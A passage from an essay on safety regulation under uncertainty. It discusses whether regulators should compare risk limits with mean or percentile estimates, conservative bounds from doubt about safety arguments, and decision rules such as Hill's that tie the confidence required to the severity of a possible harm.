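A spread of 4 means the analyst thinks the true risk could easily be hundreds of times higher or lower than the median. That is extreme, but Finkel shows that an ordinary calculation can produce it. If a risk is the product of three quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, the spread of the result is about 4.

The example limit for an accident that kills 10,000 people is 1 in a million a year. A system with a median estimate of 1 in a billion and a spread of 4 has a 95th percentile of about 0.7 in a million, so it passes an upper-percentile rule. The confidence that it meets the limit is about 96%. But its mean is about 3 in a million, three times the limit, so a regulator who used the mean would refuse it. Nearly all of that mean comes from the 4% chance that the limit is exceeded.

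The last column of the table also shows that no fixed level of confidence is equivalent to a mean rule. A regulator who uses the mean will approve a lognormal estimate with 73% confidence if its spread is 1.2, but requires almost 98% if its spread is 4. So a mean rule requires more confidence when the uncertainty is wider, regardless of the number of deaths.

### Adding risks together, and trusting the tail

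Another advantage of means is that the mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts, which isn't generally true of medians or percentiles. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, criticised nuclear analysts who summarised uncertain probabilities by their medians and then added the medians, either across accident sequences to get the chance of a core melt or across reactors to get the risk to society.

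The altered chemical B shows the problem with using percentiles. Suppose 20 different chemicals each have an independent 4% chance of carrying a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000. The 95th percentile of risk for each is zero, so an upper-percentile rule treats them all as harmless, even though there is a 56% chance that at least one is dangerous. The mean risk for each is 4 in 100,000, and adding the means gives 80 in 100,000, the correct average risk for someone exposed to all 20.

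For earthquake risk, *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* concludes that if a decision must rest on one number, the mean is always preferable to a particular percentile. This is sound advice if analysts can trust their estimate of the tail, because when uncertainty is very wide, the mean depends almost entirely on the tail.

King and Quittmeyer (2004) describe an earthquake analysis for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the rules required analysts to consider ground motions with a probability as low as 1 in 100 million a year. The analysts used lognormal distributions with no upper bound. At such low probabilities, the tails of these distributions and the wide uncertainty about large nearby earthquakes produced mean and upper-percentile ground motions that were probably physically impossible.

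The system with a spread of 4 has a milder version of this defect. About 12% of its mean comes from frequencies above one accident a year, which a few years of operation without an accident would nearly rule out. Without that part, the mean would still be more than twice the limit.

Operating experience can limit the tail even when the overall uncertainty is very large. In an analysis of US nuclear plants, Apostolakis estimates the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity from 3,839 reactor-years without one. The 5th percentile is 1.8 in a billion a year, and the 95th is 1.2 in 10,000, more than 60,000 times as high. A lognormal distribution with those percentiles would have a mean slightly above the 95th. Apostolakis's mean is 2.2 in 100,000, less than a fifth of the 95th percentile, because thousands of reactor-years without a release make the highest frequencies implausible.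 The estimate treats all the reactors as interchangeable, which Apostolakis says is invalid. For a new kind of system with no such record, the mean depends mostly on the shape the analyst assumes for the tail.

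## Does a lower limit by itself call for more confidence?

An assessor with no good reason to assume a particular tail can assume the worst possible one. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated how high the mean could be in that case. Their result implies that a lower limit can require more confidence even if nobody decides to scale confidence with severity.

Engineers use the term "demand" for each occasion when safety equipment has to work. The result also applies to a yearly limit if each year counts as one demand and a failure means the accident happens that year.

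### The worst case

Suppose an assessor will state only that a system's failure probability is at most *y*, with confidence 1 − *x* and therefore doubt *x*. Many distributions fit this statement, and we want the one with the highest mean.

If the claim is true, the failure probability could be anything from 0 to *y*, so the worst case is exactly *y*. If the claim is false, it could be anything from *y* to 1, so the worst case is 1, or certain failure. Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives

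mean = (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

When *x* and *y* are small, *xy* is negligible and the mean is about *x* + *y*, so a doubt of 1 in 1,000 adds as much to the mean as a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. This mean is an upper limit. An assessor who could describe a complete distribution would normally get a lower one.

Bloomfield and colleagues apply the formula to a limit of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000. If an assessor claims a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that leaves 9 in 10,000 for the chance that the claim is wrong, so the assessor needs about 99.91% confidence in it. A more ambitious claim hardly reduces the confidence needed, because even a claim that the system can never fail requires 99.9%. A claim of exactly 1 in 1,000 requires certainty.

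If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the required confidence is more than 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts are unlikely ever to express that much confidence, and expect that nobody would believe an expert who did.

The two systems that could kill 100 and 10,000 people have limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Suppose that each system's assessor claims a frequency ten times lower than that system's limit. The required confidence is then 99.991% for the first system and 99.99991% for the second. The second assessor can have only a hundredth as much doubt because the second limit is 100 times lower. Severity affects both requirements, but the regulator counted it only once, when setting the limit, and the higher confidence follows from that limit by arithmetic.

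Requiring the same confidence for both systems would cancel much of the difference between their limits. At 99% confidence, the worst-case mean is about 1 in 100 a year for both, however low the claimed frequencies are.

All this assumes that the regulator compares the limit with the mean. A 95th-percentile rule requires 95% confidence at every limit.

### When mistakes have a limited effect

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use a more general version of the formula. They let the assessor name the highest failure probability that is credible if the claim is wrong. If we call that value *w*, the ceiling on the mean is

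(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × *w*

In one example, an assessor has 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in a billion, and is sure that the probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The 1% doubt adds up to 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure probability, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Proving an even lower figure with the same 99% confidence would make practically no difference.

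Now suppose that a mistaken argument can leave the true risk at most 100 times above the limit. If the limit is *L* and the assessor claims a tenth of it, the ceiling equals the limit when

(1 − *x*) × 0.1*L* + *x* × 100*L* = *L*

*L* appears in every term, so it cancels. That leaves 0.1 + 99.9*x* = 1, so *x* is 0.9/99.9, or about 0.9%. The assessor needs about 99.1% confidence whether the limit is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If the true risk could be at most 100 times the claimed figure, rather than 100 times the limit, the required confidence would be about 90.9% at every limit. A lognormal estimate with a fixed spread behaves similarly, because its errors are also multiples of the estimate.

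The table gives the confidence required for a claim that the risk is ten times lower than the limit, under three assumptions about what happens if the claim is wrong.

| Limit | Failure is certain | Failure probability is 1 in 1,000 | Failure probability is 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.91% | none | 99.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.991% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9991% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
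| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99991% | 99.91% | 99.1% |

A lower limit requires more confidence in the first two columns of percentages but not in the last, where the possible size of a mistake shrinks along with the limit.

Some mistakes do shrink along with the calculated risk. If an engineer sets a component's failure rate three times too low, the final risk may also be about three times too low, whether the answer was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But if the engineers never thought of a flood, a flood is just as likely whatever risk they calculated for everything else. The lower the calculated risk, the more likely it is that such an omission accounts for most of the real risk. Bishop and colleagues mention the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of how badly wrong a safety assessment can be. Bloomfield and colleagues also consider a maximum error of a factor of 100,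 but think it harder to defend than their worst case.

For very low limits, then, it seems more realistic to assume a fixed worst case than one that falls with the limit. This supports requiring more confidence when the limit is lower, though not necessarily the extreme percentages that follow from assuming that failure is certain.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. They ask what a reader should believe after a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound, so the reader must also allow for argument doubt, the probability that the argument is wrong.

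If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the reader instead assumed that a flaw made catastrophe certain, the formula would become *x* + *y* − *xy*.

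A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so doubting the argument doesn't require doubting the conclusion as much. P(X given not A) therefore averages over harmless flaws as well as dangerous ones, and could be far below 1.

Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers as evidence that 1 in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, but the analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues regard the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. However, biomedical papers are only a rough guide to physics or engineering, and some retractions are for misconduct rather than error.

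They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The theory can be wrong, the model can leave out something important, or the calculation can contain a slip. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing about heat from radioactive decay. The true age is more than 100 times greater. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, designers who understood the relevant theory left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. Even experts who know the stakes are high can be wrong by a small or very large factor.

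### The case of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders. Critics feared that the collisions might produce a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The main reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, many at higher energies, yet the Moon and the stars are still there.

One safety analysis for the RHIC collider in the United States put the risk from dangerous matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. But this 0.3% measures doubt about the argument, not the probability of disaster.

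Adding up the doubt in each step also assumes that the argument fails if any step does. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a report on their method for judging safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend this calculation for general use. The calculation gives very low confidence in the final claim and largely ignores how the parts of an argument support one another. Two different lines of evidence for the same point, for example, should increase confidence in it.

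The RHIC argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone asking the question would be on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument, but also that such a flaw does not necessarily mean there is danger.

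Ord and colleagues derive a risk limit for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from the size of the possible harm. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it, although they stress that their numbers are illustrative.

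Severity enters this calculation once, when we divide the accepted number of deaths by 6.5 billion people. A stricter limit on expected deaths tightens the requirement. If we extended the British line this far with a slope of −1, expected deaths would stay at 0.01 a year. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 1.5 in 100 million for a year of operation.

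The weak point in applying the formula is P(X given not A), because nobody has data on how often disaster follows when a safety report is flawed. A physicist might reasonably say that disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true. Giddings and Mangano took this approach in 2008. They argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, which would let cosmic-ray evidence rule them out as a danger. Any remaining kind, they argued, would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues agree that such layers make the overall argument significantly stronger.

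According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano, a physicist at CERN, objected strongly when Ord presented the case against the collider, saying, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not to those whose results people could put right later.

Ord's reply doesn't count severity a second time, because the formula applies to small harms as well as large ones. The limit determines whether doubt about the argument matters. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths means 1,000 expected deaths. Doubt also matters less when the estimated risk is high, since it might only raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

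Ord and colleagues also answer the charge that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so disaster seems just as likely if nobody drops it. This answer works for pencils, but people may disagree about which mechanisms are plausible for a new technology, and the formula can't settle that disagreement.

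*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of risk probabilities below one in 10^40. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, lowering the estimate from one in a billion to one in 10^40 barely changes the overall probability of harm. Only more confidence in the argument, or a reason to expect safety even if the argument fails, would reduce it much.

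### Backup arguments

A second argument can provide that reason. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In practice, arguments that rely on the same theory or come from the same team may contain the same mistakes.

Bishop and colleagues propose a chain of fallback claims for the same purpose. In their earlier example, the ceiling on the mean was 1 in 100,000. Suppose the assessor can add that, if the main claim is wrong, the failure probability is still 1 in 100,000 with 99% confidence, and otherwise at most 1 in 1,000. The ceiling then falls to about 1 in 5 million. It falls because the developer has shown that a mistake in the main claim would probably do limited damage, not because the system is safer or the main claim stronger.

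Engineers can also reduce the confidence they need in one component by relying on another. At Sizewell B, a review found that it would be enough to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the protection software, instead of 1 in 10,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Later testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the case to show that neither the assessors nor the regulator had specified how much confidence was enough.

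### Is certain failure too harsh?

The 2011 paper concedes that *x* + *y* − *xy* is too conservative to be useful when an assessor has only prior beliefs. The worst case is a system that is certain to fail, and a single success rules that out.

The paper therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference to recalculate the worst case after a number of successful demands. Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a belief. The method applies this rule to whichever distribution gives the worst answer while still fitting what the assessor has said. After *n* successes, the most worrying possibility changes from certain failure to a failure probability of about 1/(*n* + 1), which is low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of surviving so far but high enough to be dangerous.

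In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure is at most 0.05%. The ceiling on the mean probability of failure is 1.05% before the system is used, 0.30% after one success, 0.085% after ten and 0.057% after fifty. The objection to assuming certain failure therefore holds for any system that people can safely try out.

But if the assessor's initial confidence stays the same, a limit 1,000 times lower requires about 1,000 times as many successes. After *n* successes, a doubt of *x* adds roughly 0.37*x*/*n* to the mean. An assessor with 99% confidence in a claim ten times lower than the limit needs 4 successes to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 4,100 to meet a limit of 1 in a million.

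For a yearly limit, 4,100 successes would mean 4,100 years of operation without an accident, or about four years for a fleet of 1,000 identical installations. People would be exposed to the risk throughout. And if the accident would kill everyone, Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies, because nobody would survive to observe a failure.

### How engineers build confidence through use

This problem arises for aircraft, where the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing by testing alone that this limit is met would take around 115,000 years. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. But if the assessor starts with 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, *n* hours without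 failure make another 10*n* likely.

The manufacturer also doesn't need to justify the fleet's whole lifetime on the first day. It can start with a few aircraft for a few months, then use their record to justify the next stage. With this "bootstrapping", Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar staged deployment for self-driving vehicles and methods for reusing evidence gathered before a software change.

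How quickly the ceiling falls depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. According to the 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues, someone who is only 80% confident in a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 must see 1,000 demands without an accident before the ceiling falls to 1 in 10,000. The ceiling can never fall below the claimed figure unless the assessor says more about the values below it, for example by giving some probability to the system having no faults. In the 2011 paper, an assessor who gives this a 90% probability, and is 99% confident in the 0.05% claim overall, can reduce the ceiling to about 0.003% after 1,000 successes. Without that belief, the ceiling would still be just above 0.05%. A belief in perfection is easier to defend for a simple, thoroughly checked device than for a complex one.

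The cautious method can also require far more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare it with a standard calculation that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. To justify about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands, the standard calculation needs 4,602 demands without failure. The cautious method needs about 47,000 in one of their examples. They also warn that for extremely low failure probabilities, the assessor's initial beliefs strongly influence the result.

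These calculations usually assume that each demand is an independent test. If successes tend to cluster, a long run without failure may reflect only that clustering, not a low failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, once assessors allow for this, further successes can eventually reduce their cautious confidence that the system meets the limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system might be free of faults. Its example is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is free of faults.

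Bishop and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. They think such claims are usually not very dangerously wrong. Such a study could replace the assumption that failure is certain when a claim is wrong with a measured probability of failure. It could also show whether wrong claims of 1 in a million leave less risk than wrong claims of 1 in 1,000. If both leave about the same risk, a lower limit requires more confidence.

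## Can graver harm justify more confidence than the limit calls for?

A lower limit can require more confidence because it leaves less room for error. Some philosophers and decision theorists go further and tie the required evidence directly to what is at stake. If they are right, severity should affect both the limit and the evidence required to show that it is met. A regulator would then have a reason to require 90% confidence that the limit is met for an accident that kills 100 people, and 99% for one that kills 10,000.

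### The cost of accepting a false claim

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. He held that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. His example, which Kaivanto and Steel (2019) repeat in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, is that we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

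Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers have to decide how much more cancer the exposed animals must develop before the difference counts as an effect of the chemical. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Because either error has consequences outside the laboratory, Douglas concludes that scientists must weigh those consequences when they choose the standard.

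Kaivanto and Steel point out that writers on inductive risk rarely explain how high the bar should be. They propose signal detection theory, which doctors use to choose the cut-off for a medical test from the costs of the two errors. For a regulator the calculation works like Finkel's for choosing a percentile. Let *c* be the confidence that a system meets its limit, *K* the cost of wrongly approving a system and *B* the cost of wrongly refusing one. Approval is the better choice when

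(1 − *c*) × *K* < *c* × *B*, or *c* > *K* / (*K* + *B*)

A regulator needs 90% confidence to approve a system if a wrongful approval is 9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. So a regulator who asks for 90% for one system and 99% for a deadlier one treats a wrongful approval of the deadlier system as 11 times as bad. That seems modest when an accident with the deadlier system would kill 100 times as many people.

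But the harm from a wrongful approval, unlike the harm from an accident, depends on how far the system's accident frequency exceeds the limit. Suppose each system has accidents 100 times as often as its limit allows. Since both limits allow 0.01 expected deaths a year, either system would kill one person a year on average. The two wrongful approvals would be equally harmful, so Rudner's principle requires the same confidence for both. The same is true of a steeper limit line, provided it falls exactly as fast as the regulator thinks the harm rises.

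A wrong claim does more harm for the second system if the resulting accident frequency doesn't fall with the limit. If a wrong claim leaves either system with an accident frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, the first kills 0.1 people a year on average and the second kills 10. The second mistake does 100 times as much harm, so a regulator who needs 91% confidence for the first system needs about 99.9% for the second. Comparing the mean estimate with the limit gave almost the same figures earlier. Rudner's principle and the mean rule are two ways of reaching the same requirement, so a regulator who applied both would count the harm from the same mistake twice.

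The loss from wrongly refusing a system matters as well. In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, a critique of the argument from inductive risk, MacGillivray (2019) objects that the argument's supporters usually treat this loss as a burden on industry alone. Needless precautions take money from other protections and can replace one risk with another. If the deadlier system would also bring larger benefits, *B* rises along with *K*, and the required confidence may not rise.

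Kaivanto and Steel add that nobody can choose a cut-off without knowing the base rate, which here is the share of systems submitted for testing that are safe. Suppose a safety test passes every safe system and 10% of unsafe ones. If half of the submitted systems are safe, a pass justifies 91% confidence. If only one in ten is safe, the same pass justifies 53%. A regulator who sets a harder test for graver harms without knowing how common unsafe systems are can't tell how much confidence a pass justifies.

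### Leaving the costs to the decision maker

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who use the results weigh the consequences. MacGillivray's discussion of floods shows one reason to separate these tasks. Overestimating the risk of a flood does different harm if the government moves a town than if it improves the evacuation plan. An assessor who adjusted the estimate for that harm would need a different estimate for every plan.

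Gregor Betz defended a similar position in 2013. He argued that scientists can avoid deciding how much certainty is enough if they state their uncertainties in sufficient detail, and he asked what authority they have to make that decision for everyone else. MacGillivray applies this to risk assessment, arguing that assessors should aim only at accuracy and that decision makers should put their values into an explicit analysis of the options.

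The two systems show what goes wrong when the assessor and the regulator both adjust for severity. Suppose the assessor's mean estimate for each system is half its limit, with a spread of 1.2. For the system that could kill 100 people, the assessor reports the mean and the regulator approves. For the system that could kill 10,000, the assessor thinks a mistake would be much worse and therefore reports the 95th percentile, which is 3.5 times the mean, or 1.75 in a million. The regulator refuses because this exceeds the limit of 1 in a million, which is already 100 times lower than the other system's because more people could die. Each acted reasonably given their role, but the regulator now believes the system exceeds its limit by 75%, when the assessor's mean estimate is half the limit.

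Jeffrey's rule prevents this because only the regulator weighs deaths, but the assessor can still report how firm the estimate is. MacGillivray suggests that assessors state how much they expect new data to change their probabilities, and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports its confidence in its estimates. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) gives the IPCC's findings on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC considers it likely, with high confidence, that the figure is between 2.5 and 4°C, and very likely, but with only medium confidence, that it is below 5°C. Readers can use these findings without any climate scientist having to judge how bad 5°C would be.

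### Choosing what to report

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. A scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% must accept that 90% is the right figure, and that could also be wrong. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, develop the point in a reply to MacGillivray. An assessor has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise to be. Each choice trades the chance of leaving something out against the chance of giving an answer too vague to use.

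Douglas's dioxin studies contain many such choices. Scientists choose a method, judge which data are sound and interpret the results, and the public officials who receive the final number may never hear about these decisions. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, describe the choice between a model in which dioxin is harmless below some dose and one in which any dose adds some risk. MacGillivray proposes running several models and reporting all the results. Hicks and colleagues ask who then decides which models to run, and how many.

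No formal method makes all of an assessor's choices, but that doesn't justify choosing the more alarming model because the accident would kill more people. That choice raises the estimate without improving it. If the regulator's limit already reflects the deaths, it also counts them a second time, where the double counting is harder to notice. A graver harm can be a good reason to investigate further, for example by spending another month searching for causes of failure that nobody has considered. This extra work does improve the estimate, and MacGillivray accepts that the effort spent on analysing uncertainty should match the scale of the problem.

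MacGillivray and his critics also nearly agree about who should make the remaining choices. He thinks the argument from inductive risk makes more sense for the institutions that write the rules for assessors, since they have the time and authority to weigh errors openly. Hicks and colleagues want institutions to support assessors in making these choices, guided by public values. An agency that writes both the limit and the estimation rules can at least check whether severity affects both.

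Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that social values should play no role in scientific standards of evidence, because researchers can set those standards for scientific reasons and social values would weaken the justification of the results. They also separate the question of whether a scientific claim has enough support from whether to act on it. Approving a system is a decision to act, so their case against Rudner doesn't settle how much proof a regulator should require.

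*Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) describes a different way stakes could affect belief. In its model, people make mistakes when they interpret evidence. When the stakes are higher and lopsided, those mistakes do more harm, so people do better by reacting less to the evidence and relying more on what they already believed. This is a reason for caution, but not always a reason to refuse approval. In this model, a regulator who initially thought a new system was probably safe would be slower to abandon that view when more was at stake.

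### Bets on an unknown urn

The arguments so far assume that a probability is all a decision maker needs. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with a puzzle about bets. Weirich gives a simple version in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, with two urns of 100 balls, each ball either red or green. The first urn holds 50 of each colour. You know nothing about the mix in the second. You win $100 if you draw a red ball, and you may choose the urn. Most people choose the first. Most people also choose the first when the prize is for drawing green instead.

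No set of probabilities explains both choices. Choosing the first urn both for red and for green implies that each color is more likely there than in the second. But the probabilities of red and green add up to 1 in each urn, so they can't both be higher in the first.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that people choose this way because they trust one probability more than the other. As Weirich describes their rule, the decision maker lists every set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, ranks them by how well the evidence supports them, and drops those below some level of reliability. The decision maker then finds each option's lowest expected value under the remaining sets and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If the decision maker drops every mix of the second urn outside 25 to 75 red balls, a bet on red there has a lowest expected value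 of $25. A bet on either red or green from the first urn has an expected value of $50.

How many probability estimates to drop depends on how willing the decision maker is to risk dropping the correct ones. Gärdenfors and Sahlin don't model how that willingness should vary with the stakes, so their rule is a reason for caution about unreliable estimates in general, but no particular reason for more caution about 10,000 deaths than about 100.

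Weirich prefers to keep ordinary expected utility, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and to treat an option's riskiness as part of its outcome. Every outcome of a bet on the unknown urn is then slightly worse, because the person had to accept an unreliable probability to get it. He considers the objection that this counts risk twice, since some theorists believe expected utility already handles risk. He replies that risk is part of what a person gets from a risky choice, so leaving it out would misstate the option's value.

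That reply is convincing for someone who dislikes gambling on unknown odds, but less so for a regulator acting for other people. If residents near a plant lose sleep because nobody can tell them the odds, their worry is a real harm and should be counted once. The regulator's own discomfort is a weaker reason to burden the public.

### Hill's rule

In *Confidence and decision*, the decision theorist Brian Hill (2013) proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may play a role in the decision. By confidence he means how sure someone is of a probability, such as the probability of one half for each urn.

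The first of the rule's two parts is a confidence ranking, a family of sets of probability distributions, each contained in the next. Larger sets support only vaguer claims, but the decision maker holds those claims with more confidence. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the sets to circles of scientists. A claim that every working scientist accepts has more standing than one on which only the leading researchers agree.

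The second part is a cautiousness coefficient, *D*, which assigns a set to each level of stakes. Higher stakes get the same set or a larger one. In the version that Hill works out in full, the stakes *σ* of an option are set by its worst possible consequence, however unlikely. The value of an option *f* is then

the lowest value of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) for any *p* in *D*(*σ*(*f*))

where *s* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*s*) is its probability and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is how good the result of choosing *f* would be in that state. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest value.

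Hill's example is a regional governor who approves a factory after experts put the chance that its fumes reach nearby farmland at no more than 1 in 100,000. A second project, for genetically modified maize, depends on the same winds, so the probability is the same, but its benefits and possible harm are both 1,000 times larger. By expected utility, the decision should be the same for both, but the governor hesitates over the maize because the experts disagreed and more is at stake.

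Hill's numerical example is an urn with a million balls, where drawing a red ball brings the loss and drawing a blue one brings the gain. The governor knows that at most 10,000 balls are red, and his advisers estimate that at most 10 are.

| Bet | Gain | Loss | Value if 10 balls are red | Value if 10,000 are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | $10,000 | $1 million | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Larger | $10 million | $1 billion | about $10 million | −$100,000 |

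Hill's governor trusts the advisers only for the smaller bet, and so accepts it and rejects the larger. A governor who trusted them for both bets would take both, and one who ignored them would take neither.

### Where severity enters Hill's rule

Severity affects this rule's result in two ways. The billion-dollar loss lowers the value of the larger bet, and its size also means that the rule multiplies the loss by the more pessimistic probability. Hill considers the second effect legitimate because it changes how sure the governor must be before he relies on his beliefs, while the beliefs stay the same. Hill treats that required confidence as an attitude of the decision maker, much like a taste. Experts can therefore supply the confidence ranking and policy makers the cautiousness coefficient, which keeps the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted.

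Counting severity again in the proof required has no effect when the probability is well established. If a million draws from an urn have come out half black, every set in the ranking that anyone would reasonably use puts the chance of black at one half, and raising the stakes changes nothing. Hill also describes a nuclear component whose failure probability has a 95% statistical confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.0005, and a 99% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. A regulator who used the upper end of the first interval for a smelting plant and of the second for a reactor would judge the reactor by a failure probability 30% higher. Better data would bring the two intervals closer together and shrink this difference.

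This lets Hill answer the suggestion that a regulator who wants more caution should simply lower the limit. Suppose two systems could each kill 10,000 people. Long experience shows that the first has an accident frequency between 0.7 and 0.8 in a million a year. The second has a mean estimate of 0.4 in a million, but the regulator can't confidently exclude 3 in a million. A regulator who requires high confidence that a system meets the existing limit of 1 in a million approves the first and refuses the second. One who halves the limit and compares it with the mean estimate does the opposite. So requiring more confidence for graver harms differs from lowering the limit, because it penalises weak evidence without affecting well-understood systems. The drawback is that the regulator approves the system that, on the best estimate, will kill nearly twice as many people.

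Hill's main reason for accepting that drawback is that the beliefs we rely on should suit the decision. Trivial decisions don't need well-supported beliefs, but relying on hunches when many lives are at stake seems irresponsible. Most people would agree, but expected utility theory can explain much of this intuition, because a mistaken hunch does more harm when more lives depend on it, which makes further investigation more valuable. Hill's argument depends on the narrower intuition that the governor should hesitate even though the benefits have grown as much as the harm. That intuition is weaker, and it may come from a suspicion that contaminating a whole region's crops is more than 1,000 times as bad as one poor harvest. If so, the governor has understated the severity and should correct the figure.

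Hill also defends the rule by its formal properties. Standard theories of cautious choice require that multiplying every gain and loss by the same number leaves preferences unchanged. Hill requires only that a preference for the certain loss still hold when the stakes rise. Someone who would rather lose $12.50 for certain than risk losing $50 must also prefer a certain loss of $250 to the same risk of losing $1,000, but someone who prefers the certain loss at the higher stakes may still take the risk at the lower ones. He also shows that people whose betting prices depend on the stakes in this way need not accept combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. Willingness to accept such combinations is commonly treated as a sign of irrationality.

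But a thousand copies of the smaller bet, all on the same draw, are exactly the larger bet, so a governor who looked at each copy separately would accept them all and end up with the gamble he had rejected. Weirich deals with a related difficulty by requiring people to judge each new bet together with those they have already made, and Hill's governor could do the same. A regulator would then have to add up the possible losses from every plant with the same untested design. A hundred plants that could each kill 100 people would together need as much confidence as one that could kill 10,000.

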